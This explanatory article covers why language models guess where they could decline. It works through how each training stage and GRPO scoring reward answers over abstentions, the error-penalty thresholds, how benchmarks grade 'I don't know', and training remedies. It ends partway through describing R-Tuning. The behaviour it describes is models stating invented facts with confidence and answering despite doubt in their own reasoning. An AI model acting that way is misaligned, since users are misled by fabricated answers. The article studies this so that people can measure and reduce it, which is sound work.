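# Scoring Attempts in Training and Abstaining in Deployment: Why Language Models Learn to Answer When They Should Decline

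## How models are scored in training, and the ways a model can decline to answer

Large language models are programs that produce text in reply to a prompt. Developers improve them by scoring their responses. A definite answer is much easier to score than an admission of ignorance, because a program can compare it with the correct answer. This kind of training rewards correct answers but usually gives no reward for "I don't know". An abstention is a response that declines to answer because the model does not know the answer or because the question has none. A hallucination is a plausible false statement that the model presents as fact. Models often hallucinate when they could have abstained.

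*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a model answering when it should have declined. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. The prompt asked for a day and month only if the model knew them. In three tries, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

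Suppose a developer had used the same question in training, with a program to check each reply against the true date. Each of those three dates would have scored zero, and so would "I don't know". A wrong date would therefore have scored no worse than declining, while a guess has a one in 365 chance of being right, according to *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the OpenAI post that accompanied the paper. Outside training, someone who wants the date for a card or a form receives "15 June", with nothing in the reply to suggest that the model made it up.

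A failed attempt in training is cheap and can teach the model something. In deployment its cost falls on the user.

### What earns the score at each stage

Training runs through several stages, and what earns a good score changes from one to the next. A convenient example is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data and the intermediate versions along with the finished models. (Many developers release only the last of these, or nothing.)

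Pretraining comes first and takes most of the training time. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, it took about 47 of 56 days. The model reads trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so the loss falls as the model makes real text more likely. As OpenAI points out, no label marks any statement in the text as true or false. A model can learn spelling by reading enough text because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern. If it has read thousands of sentences about birthdays but none about a particular person's, it has still learned the form of such a sentence and can complete it with a date. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum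 and colleagues, 2026) describes this objective as optimising plausibility, not correctness.

Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to reply to prompts rather than just continue text. The developer collects prompts, each with a reference response written by a person or another model, and trains the model to make that response likely. The loss has the same form as before but counts only the tokens of the response. It is the sum of −log p(y | x), where x is the prompt and y the reference. The model's own answers are not scored. If the reference for the birthday question is a date, the model learns to produce a date, whether or not anything in its pretraining supported one. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *TruthRL* of the ordinary version of the method, in which every example is an answer. A developer can add examples that read "I don't know", but must then work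 out which questions that particular model cannot answer.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, each response gets a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. When the scores are based on human preferences, people compare responses to the same prompt and choose the one they like better. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices and uses its output as the score. The score measures predicted approval, so "I don't know" can score well or badly depending on what the raters liked. A reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those it was trained on, so developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model being trained close to its starting point, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) explains. Some developers don't use a reward model. Olmo 3, for example, uses direct preference optimization, which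 works from pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports about 200,000 pairs for the smaller "thinking" model in the family.

The last stage is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It replaces the reward model with a checker, a program or reference answer used to mark responses right or wrong without human judgement. For a mathematics problem, the checker compares the final answer with the known one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* uses a rule that gives 1 if the response contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A score with only these two values is called a binary reward, and under this rule "I don't know" scores 0. Because a fixed rule does not become less accurate as the model changes, developers can drop the penalty for moving away from the starting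 model, as the Olmo team did in training on about 105,000 prompts. However, a checker only works for questions with a known right answer.

### One step of GRPO

A common way to update the model from its scores is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A raw score is hard to interpret without knowing what score to expect on that question, since a 1 is more informative on a hard question than on an easy one. The older method, proximal policy optimization, estimates the expected score with an additional model, typically about as large as the one being trained. GRPO instead samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the expectation. The scores can come from a reward model or from a checker. *DeepSeekMath* used a reward model and sampled 64 responses to each question.

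Eight are enough to show the arithmetic. Say the prompt asks for the year in which two countries signed a minor treaty, and the model gets it right about a quarter of the time. Of its eight responses, two give the right year, five give a wrong one, and one declines. The checker returns 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, and the group mean is 2/8 = 0.25. Each response's advantage is its reward minus that mean:

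A = r − mean(r)

| Response | Reward | Advantage | Advantage ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right year (2 responses) | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| Wrong year (5 responses) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| "I don't know" (1 response) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Every token in a response receives that response's advantage, so the update makes the tokens of the two right responses more likely and those of the other six less likely, within a limit on how much one step can change the model. Even if the reasoning in a wrong response was sound until the last line, the update makes all of its tokens less likely. The update penalizes the abstention by the same amount per response as an answer with an invented year.

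Whether scoring errors at −1 instead of 0 fixes this depends entirely on the score for abstaining. Wei and colleagues describe a binary reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else. On the same eight responses, the mean reward becomes −0.5, and the advantages double to +1.5 for correct answers and −0.5 for the rest. The abstention still gets the same advantage as the wrong years.

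The last column of the table shows the standard version of GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here 0.433. This division changes neither the sign of an advantage nor the order of the responses, so the plain difference is enough for most purposes. But it does change how much each question counts. A group that splits four right and four wrong has a standard deviation of 0.5, so division doubles its advantages. A seven-to-one split has a standard deviation of 0.331, so division roughly triples them. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* treats this extra weight on very easy and very hard questions as a bias, and its variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves the division out. The variant also removes a division by response length, which had reduced the penalty for long wrong answers. In actual training with groups of eight, the effect of dividing by the standard deviation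 looks modest. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports an average multiplier of 2.84 on a set of hard prompts and 2.43 on easy ones.

A larger difference in the same experiment came from groups of responses that produced no update. If all eight responses get the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the model at that step. The hard prompts produced a usable update on an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 5.26 for the easy ones. The birthday question would usually produce no update. If the model gave seven wrong dates and one "I don't know", the checker would score all eight as zero, so training would not reinforce the "I don't know" that a user would have wanted.

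### Four reasons to decline

So far "I don't know" has stood for every kind of declining, but a model can decline for different reasons. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues in the *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, defines abstention broadly as "the refusal to answer a query" and looks at it from three perspectives. The first is the query, which may be ambiguous or incomplete, lack necessary context, or ask for something that nobody could know. The second is the model's knowledge, since the question may be fine but the model too likely to get it wrong. The third is human values, which covers requests that endanger safety or privacy and questions that ask a chatbot for its personal opinions.

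The survey also expresses this as a formula. For a prompt x and a candidate response y, a(x) is the degree to which the prompt has an answer, c(x, y) is the model's confidence in the response, and h is the degree to which the prompt and response accord with human values. Each ranges from 0 to 1. The system abstains fully, r(x, y) = 1, if any of the three is 0, and returns the response, r(x, y) = 0, if all three are 1. In all other cases, the designer chooses a function that combines them, such as a weighted average or a set of cut-offs. The formula describes an ideal system and does not include a way to obtain the three numbers. The survey warns that confidence is a poor substitute for the other two; a model can, for example, be very confident in a recipe that it ought to withhold.

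Models that use tools, such as a web browser or a mailbox, may also have to decline because they lack the tool a task requires. The three perspectives don't treat this reason separately. For example, a request to email a file to a colleague is clear and harmless, and the model may be able to write the message, but if it has no way to send mail, it can't complete the task and the honest response is to say so. The closest category in the survey is a query with insufficient context, but here the model lacks a tool, and could complete the task if someone supplied it.

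That makes four reasons, and a single private person's birthday can illustrate them all:

- The model lacks the knowledge. The date is in some local newspaper, but the model never picked it up, and a different model might have.
- The question has no answer. No record gives the date, so nobody could answer from what is available. Kalai and colleagues use unlisted birthdays as an example of questions that will defeat models however good they become.
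- The task cannot be done with the tools at hand. The user asks the model to look the date up in a registry, and the model has no access to the registry.
- The request is harmful. The model has the date, and the user has said that he wants it in order to open a bank account in that person's name.

Only the last has nothing to do with whether the model could succeed, so it is useful to reserve the word "refusal" for declining on grounds of harm or lack of permission. Usage in the literature is inconsistent. Wen and colleagues call every kind of declining "abstention", while "refusal" is used in some of the training methods they review for declining because the model does not know the answer. The difference in causes matters for training. A developer can write a policy on harmful requests that holds for many models, because harm depends on the request and its circumstances. But knowledge varies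 between models and changes as a model is trained, so no fixed list of questions to decline will stay right for long.

A model can also decline partially. Wen and colleagues count a reply such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as partial abstention, with r between 0 and 1. They place disclaimers, and replies that present several views without preferring one, on the same spectrum. They class ignoring the question, or answering a different one without saying so, as a failure to follow instructions rather than as abstention. A model can also give a less specific answer, such as "sometime in autumn" when it has no basis for naming a day, or ask what the user means. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?", and each gave a specific but wrong expansion where a reliable human assistant would have admitted ignorance or asked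 for context.

A checker that gives only two scores can't record these degrees. "I'm not certain, but perhaps 15 June" gives a date, so it counts as an attempt, and the checker scores the date and ignores the hedge. A request for context scores zero, and so does "sometime in autumn", even though it is true of Kalai's birthday and closer than any of the three dates DeepSeek-V3 gave.

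## Why scoring only right answers favours guessing

Take a question that a model would answer correctly with probability p, its success rate on that question. Under a binary reward, an attempt earns 1 with probability p and 0 the rest of the time, so its expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

When a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns zero, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance, so a model that abstained on a thousand such questions would score between two and three points less, on average, than one that guessed.

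Kalai and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the model may be uncertain in any way about which response the grader will accept. They assume that the list of plausible responses is finite and includes a correct response that isn't an abstention. At least one such response must then have a positive chance of being correct, so its expected score is higher than that of abstaining. The result doesn't hold if the question has no correct answer and the grader accepts nothing, because an invented answer then scores 0, the same as "I don't know".

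### The error penalty and the confidence threshold

Now suppose a wrong answer loses λ points, while a correct one still earns 1 and an abstention 0. The expected score of an attempt becomes p − λ(1 − p). This is above zero when p(1 + λ) > λ, which gives the condition

p > t = λ/(1 + λ)

The quantity t is the confidence threshold. Above it, answering pays better than abstaining.

| Error penalty λ | Threshold t | Expected score of an attempt with p = 0.6 | Better choice at p = 0.6 |
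|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues pairs the threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2. This is a slip, and the later *Nature* version has 3.)

A developer can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving partial credit for abstaining. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −λ, where λ = t/(1 − t). The best strategy is therefore the same on an exam that takes off 3 points for an error as on one that gives 75% credit for a blank.

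More generally, if a correct answer scores a, an abstention b and a wrong answer c, the threshold is (b − c)/(a − c). When b equals c, as in the +1 and −1 binary reward described earlier, the threshold is zero, no matter how low they are.

The formula gives the best policy if the model's p is known exactly. A real model has only an estimate of p, and if that estimate is too high, the model will answer too often under any penalty. The estimate's accuracy depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration can be poor even in strong models. When Kalai and colleagues told four frontier models that each error would lose 3 or 9 points, all four finished below zero, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

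The threshold rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out an optimal rule for when a pattern recognition system should reject a case, meaning decline to classify it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes his model as giving one penalty to a misclassification and another to a rejection, with the aim of minimising the expected total. The best classifier rejects a case when the expected penalty for classifying it exceeds the penalty for rejecting it. If the penalty is 1 for an error and d for a rejection, classifying has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so the system should reject whenever p is below 1 − d. For example, suppose a machine sorts letters by address, and passing a letter to a clerk costs a tenth as much as sending it to the wrong town. The machine should sort a letter only if it has at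 least a 90% chance of sorting it correctly, which matches the λ = 9 row of the table.

### Why pretrained models already guess

Rewards can't be the whole explanation, because models invent facts after pretraining alone, before anyone has scored their answers. Kalai and colleagues trace this to the statistics of fitting a model to text by comparing writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them.

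In the recognition task, half the examples are valid statements from the training distribution and half are random plausible errors. Any language model can serve as a classifier here. One checks whether the probability it assigns to a statement is above a cut-off of 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and counts the statement as valid if so. The theorem then relates the model's rate of generating errors to its rate of misclassifying statements:

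error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid responses. For one person's birthday there are two of them, the true date and "I don't know", against 364 wrong dates, so the ratio takes only about half a percentage point off the bound. A model that has no means of telling true birthdays from false ones will misclassify many of them, and the inequality says that it must also produce many false ones.

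The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It compares the probability the model places on statements above the cut-off with the probability the real distribution places there. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If the two amounts differed, scaling all the above-cut-off probabilities up or down by a small factor would reduce the loss, so training would not yet have reached a minimum. However, the bound allows a model with a large δ to make few errors. For example, a model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would fit the training text very badly and its δ would be large.

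The researchers derive a more concrete bound for facts with no pattern behind them. The error rate should be at least about the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound draws on Alan Turing's method of using the share of items that appear only once in a sample to estimate how likely the next draw is to be something new. When many items have appeared only once, there are probably many more that have not appeared at all. If a birthday was never in the data, the pretrained model can only fill in a plausible date.

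The 20% figure leaves out the correction terms. The full bound subtracts 2/|E|, δ, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples and δ at zero, the corrections come to about 12 percentage points, so the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8%. With a hundred million examples, it is about 18%. The rule of thumb is therefore reliable for very large collections of facts but guarantees little for small ones. The bound can't be improved much, because there is a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is close to the one-off share.

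The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The training data contains no errors.
- It consists of prompts and responses, with the prompts drawn from the same distribution that the model will later face. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic, but expect more errors where it fails.
- Each correct answer is random and independent of the others, and there is only one way to write it.

The bound still holds even if the training data includes abstentions. People who wrote "I don't know" in the training text were reporting gaps in their own knowledge, and a model can learn little from these about which facts it will lack itself.

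Facts that appear only once in the training data don't account for every false statement. Most publications should appear more than once because they are cited in many places, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these come from how a neural network stores titles. Letter-counting errors are a separate problem, likely caused by models processing text as tokens rather than letters. In ten trials reported in the preprint, DeepSeek-V3 gave two or three as the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK".

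Hallucination is not inevitable in a finished product, because the bound applies to calibrated pretrained models and later training can break the calibration by moving probability from dates to "I don't know". Whether it does depends on what developers reward and measure.

### How popular benchmarks grade "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined four leaderboards to find out what developers measure. Stanford's HELM Capabilities and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard each combine several existing tests, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam are tests with their own leaderboards. Nine of the ten evaluations across the four give essentially no credit for abstaining. MMLU-Pro and GPQA, for example, are multiple-choice exams without a "don't know" option. SWE-bench runs tests on a model's fix for a reported software fault, so a broken fix and an honest "I couldn't find the cause" both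 fail.

The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations. An abstention could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

Ten headline evaluations are a small sample, and less prominent tests can treat abstention more favourably. HELM's wider collection includes a test of social bias in which "I don't know" is often the correct answer, because the question gives no grounds for blaming either of the two people it describes. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error as well as accuracy. Kalai and colleagues don't regard calibration error as a measure of hallucination, since a model that answered every question wrongly with a stated confidence of 0% would have a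 calibration error of zero.

A good hallucination test added to the existing benchmarks would have to outweigh the points that models lose by abstaining on nearly all the others. If two models know the same things and one guesses when unsure while the other declines, the one that guesses scores higher on every test that counts only correct answers. The preprint contrasts hallucination with a trivial fault, the overuse of "Certainly" at the start of replies. One extra test can fix that habit because dropping the word doesn't lower a model's score on any other test.

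Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how large the effect can be. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on it:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score with λ = 0 | Score with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When GPT-5-mini answered, it was right 43% of the time, compared with 21% for o4-mini. Their scores are equal at an error penalty λ of only about 0.08, and any larger penalty puts GPT-5-mini ahead. When the prompt said that only correct answers would count, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and scored 21.8% to o4-mini's 20.2%, which shows that o4-mini's original lead did not come from knowing more.

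### What was already known

One objection to the incentive argument is that it is decades old, familiar from Chow's work and from exams with negative marking. Kalai and colleagues largely accept this. They cite Chow, describe error penalties as an established idea, and say in the preprint that others had already noticed that right-or-wrong grading does not measure hallucination.

They claim that other parts of the work are new. In the theory, they point to the link between classifying statements and generating them, and to a version of the one-off bound that covers prompts and abstentions, which an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala left out. They also propose an open rubric, a question that states how errors and abstentions will be scored. Most earlier schemes applied the penalty afterwards, without showing it to the model. They want these scoring rules stated in the benchmarks that developers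 already compete on, rather than in new tests of hallucination.

The objection succeeds against the threshold formula but is weaker against the survey, which reports how people in one field grade their systems. Chow's designer knew the penalties and could build them into the classifier, whereas graders and users usually don't tell a language model how much an error would matter.

### Learning to guess and being selected for guessing

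Scoring only right answers could encourage guessing in two ways. Training rewards could teach a model to guess by changing its weights, or leaderboards could favour models that guess because developers keep the versions with the best benchmark scores. Discussions of hallucination often merge these claims, but either could be true without the other. For example, a developer might train with a reward that ranks abstentions above errors, then release the version with the highest accuracy, which would tend to be the one that guessed most.

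The survey and the SimpleQA comparison concern model selection, and they show that an accuracy leaderboard would favour a model that guesses. Developers pay attention to these tests, and Google and OpenAI publish results on several of them. Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy on four frontier models, withholding an answer when two attempts disagreed, and it reduced both errors and accuracy in every case. The evidence does not establish how often a developer has rejected a more careful model because of its accuracy. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini, even though GPT-5-mini had the lower SimpleQA score.

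Neither version of the paper tests the claim about training by training a model under different rewards. The claim rests on the expected-score argument and on the arithmetic of methods like GRPO, which penalize abstentions and wrong answers equally, but only in groups that contain a correct response. With eight guesses at a birthday per group, only about 2% of groups would contain one. The pressure to guess is therefore much stronger on questions that the model gets right fairly often. If training also makes a model guess on hopeless questions, it is probably because the model carries over a habit learned on easier ones. Measuring the effect requires training the same model under two rewards and comparing the results, as Wei and colleagues' *TruthRL* does.

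In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that a deployed model keeps following the guessing strategy it learned in training. He recalls guessing on multiple-choice tests at school but never writing "John Smith" for a historical figure he couldn't name, though about one person in 10,000 has that name and a wrong guess would have lost him no marks. He was too embarrassed to do it, but he says a model has no such restraint, and over an enormous number of training examples even wild guesses sometimes turn out to be right. He attributes the cases where models do decline to later training, in which companies reduce the guessing until they find the level acceptable.

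The pretraining loss penalises confidence in the wrong token, so the best policy is to spread probability over the candidates in proportion to how likely they are. A definite wrong date appears only when the system draws one token from that distribution. Alexander attributes the guessing to pretraining, where he says a wrong guess goes unpunished, but his description fits a binary reward better, because a binary reward penalises a wrong answer no more than a blank.

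He also reports that researchers have found features associated with deception active in models while they hallucinate, and takes this as a sign that the models have some awareness that they are guessing. If so, they have at least some of the information needed to apply a threshold. The GPT-5-mini result also supports this. Its abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5% when the prompt asked for a best guess, which looks more like a response to the rules implied by the prompt than a fixed habit.

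### Current models, with errors and abstentions counted apart

Comparing models more fairly requires counting correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, publishes a benchmark that does this. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 economically important topics. The benchmark's main score runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as correct ones. Abstentions neither add nor subtract points. This is the λ = 1 rule, with a threshold of 50%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which Kalai and colleagues cite, uses the same +1 and −1 scoring and calls it "net score".

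The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", and the name is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

wrong / (wrong + partial + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out correct answers, so the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. It can be very high even in a model that is usually correct.

According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model at its release in April, 57%, but also a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. GPT-5.5 failed to answer 43% of the questions correctly, and on 86% of those, or about 37% of the whole test, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

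Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 in October 2026 and removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original. The table shows two of the leading models on version 1.1 alongside GPT-5.5's result on the original. Figures marked ≈ are calculated from the published ones, with some rounding.

| Model | Version | Correct | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
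|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | original | 57% | ≈37% | ≈6% | 86% | ≈20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | ≈22% | ≈10% | ≈70% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | ≈59% | ≈5% | ≈37% | 11% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model on version 1.1, and Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score. Per hundred questions, Fable gives about nine more correct answers than Carbon and about seventeen more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalised. The two score equally when λ is a little over 0.5 (a threshold of about 35%), so someone who considers a wrong answer half as bad as a correct one is good should have no strong preference between them.

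Accuracy and restraint were also separate strengths when the benchmark began. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's initial lead to a low hallucination rate, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to high accuracy. That description no longer fits Anthropic's most accurate model, Fable 5.1, which has a hallucination rate of roughly 70%.

A low hallucination rate is not by itself evidence of knowledge, since a program that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on version 1.1, at 4%, but its net score falls outside the top three, which means it answered fewer than half the questions correctly. On an earlier edition of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

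The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. If GPT-5.5 had learned the answers to the roughly 6% of questions that it declined or got only partly right, and nothing else had changed, it would have answered 63% of questions correctly and 37% wrongly. Its hallucination rate would have risen from 86% to 100% without any new errors.

This matters more now that the rate counts towards a headline ranking. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the company's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine evaluations. Accuracy contributes 10% and one minus the hallucination rate contributes 5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. If a model gets half the questions right and answers half of the rest wrongly, an extra attempt raises its index score only if it is more than about two-thirds likely to be correct. The index also includes a version of Humanity's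 Last Exam, weighted at 10%, where a wrong answer still scores no lower than an abstention.

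## Training on answerable questions, and adding questions and tasks that cannot be completed

Developers fill RLVR training sets with problems that have known answers, because a checker needs one. A model trained only on such problems is never rewarded for noticing that a problem has no answer. It may also learn to assume that every problem has a solution, which is true in training but not afterwards. When a competition problem in the training set seems to lack a condition, the model does best to reread the problem or supply a likely value. If a user later forgets to include a number, the model may make one up and base its answer on it.

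One remedy is to add problems without answers to the training set and reward the model for declining them.

### The Hallucination Tax experiment

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured both the damage and this remedy. ("Reinforcement finetuning" is their name for RLVR.) They began with DeepScaleR, a set of 40,307 mathematics problems, many from competitions, and had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite answerable problems as unanswerable ones. The instructions gave o3-mini five ways to do it:

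- delete a condition that the solution depends on
- make a condition vague, so that "the set {1, 2, 3, ..., 2015}" becomes "the set of some positive integers"
- introduce a condition that conflicts with real-world logic
- ask about an object that the problem never mentions
- remove the question itself

o3-mini chose the method, and could leave a problem alone if every change would look silly, such as a clock showing 25:15.

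In one of the original problems, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, beginning with 1, and then erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, so the erased number must be 7. Without the words "beginning with 1", four different sets of integers fit the description, and the erased number could be 7, 21, 37 or 40. A model trained with ordinary RLVR assumed, with no basis in the problem, that there were 18 integers, and answered 37. A model whose training included unanswerable problems output "I don't know". Its reasoning also included the false claim that infinitely many sets would fit, but the checker graded only the final answer.

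Two of the researchers checked 300 random samples of rewritten problems from o3-mini and GPT-4o. They judged 87% of o3-mini's rewrites correct, against 67% of GPT-4o's, so they used o3-mini. About one in eight of the training problems labelled unanswerable was therefore probably defective, and where such a problem still had an answer, the reward favoured declining to answer it. The two researchers' judgments agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52), since showing that an olympiad problem no longer has an answer can take real mathematical work.

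Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. The reward depended on the type of question:

| Question | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unanswerable | – | 0 | 1 |

On answerable questions this is still the binary reward, with nothing for an honest abstention. However, the model doesn't see the labels. Suppose it puts the chance that a question is unanswerable at q, and would get it right with probability p if an answer exists. Answering then earns (1 − q)p on average and abstaining earns q, so abstaining pays better when

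p < q/(1 − q)

For a model that can't tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, q is the share of unanswerable questions in training. If that share is 10%, the model should decline any question it has less than about an 11% chance of answering correctly. At 30% the threshold rises to about 43%, and at 50% the model should decline everything. A rise in abstention therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has learned to recognise missing information. The model also has to keep answering complete questions.

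Shi and colleagues trained four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with proximal policy optimization. Ordinary RLVR lowered every model's abstention rate on all three sets of unanswerable questions. The widely quoted fall of more than 80% is relative and describes the larger drops. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined to answer 30% of the unanswerable word problems in the UMWP set before training and 8% afterwards, a relative fall of 73%. Even before RLVR, the models answered most unanswerable questions.

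The next table compares ordinary RLVR with the same training when unanswerable problems replace 10% of the training mix. The last column is the unweighted average of the published accuracies on five mathematics tests.

| Model | Abstains on UMWP | Abstains on rewritten problems | Abstains on unanswerable factual questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
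| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 33.8% → 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 49.4% → 47.2% |

The remedy worked well on the three larger models but hardly at all on the smallest, and average accuracy fell by two to four percentage points. The largest drop was on a set of 40 competition problems, where the smallest model fell from 57% to 47%. That model still rarely abstained after training, so over-abstention probably doesn't explain its drop. Over-abstention might explain the other models' losses, but Shi and colleagues don't report how often the models declined solvable problems, so their figures don't show whether the models abstained too often or became worse at mathematics.

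They also tried other proportions of unanswerable problems. At 1% of the training set, these problems had little effect. At 30%, even the smallest model declined about 90% of unanswerable questions. The loss of accuracy was larger at 50%, where average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for the Llama model. A model that could not distinguish the two kinds of question should have stopped answering altogether at that mix, but these models kept most of their accuracy, so they had evidently learned something about which problems were incomplete.

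### Do released models show the same damage?

Those were small models that one group trained on mathematics. A broader check on models in use came from Meta, where Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, assembled more than 35,000 questions from 17 existing datasets and three that they adapted themselves. One of their examples is an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg/kg, without giving the dog's weight. The benchmark covers six situations in which a model should abstain:

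- Nobody has a documented, agreed answer, and further details would not help.
- The question rests on a false premise.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training data ended.
- The answer depends on personal viewpoint or experience.
- The background information leaves out something essential.
- The user's intention is unclear.

The datasets also contain answerable questions, so a model can't do well on every measure by declining everything. For mathematics and science, the researchers chose problems that give a few sentences of context before the question, and made a copy of each without the context. Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time on a test sample. The main measure was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained.

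Recall ranged from near-perfect on a small set of famous unknowns to almost zero on medical questions with missing details. Model size made almost no difference to recall across Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters, although larger models usually answer more questions correctly.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct. The reasoning models' abstention performance was 24% lower on average, and it was lower even in mathematics and science, where their accuracy had improved. They often invented the missing context, as in the blackboard example.

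This comparison is weaker evidence about RLVR than it seems, because both reasoning models learned by imitating reasoning text from other models. More direct evidence comes from Tülu 3, whose developers released a version of the model after each stage of training. Abstention recall generally rose during supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization, then fell during RLVR. But for questions with missing context, it had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, possibly because the training data contained few such prompts. So supervised fine-tuning can also teach a model to fill in missing information instead of abstaining.

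The models' reasoning text often expressed doubt about whether something was missing, but their final answers did not reflect it. Giving s1.1 more room to reason raised its accuracy but reduced its abstention on unanswerable word problems, though OpenAI's o1 showed no such clear pattern. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) that described when to abstain raised recall with little loss of precision. If an instruction alone can produce many of the missing abstentions, part of the problem is that the model answers despite expressing doubt, and training on unanswerable questions can address that part directly.

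### R-Tuning: labels taken from the model's own failures

Unanswerable problems teach a model about defective questions, not about gaps in its own knowledge, which call for labels specific to that model. An early method for making them came from Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*. It has three steps:

1. Put every question in a fine-tuning set to the pretrained model once, and compare its answer with the reference.
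2. Sort the questions the model got right into a "certain" set and the rest into an "uncertain" set.
3. Fine-tune the model on both sets, with different targets for each.

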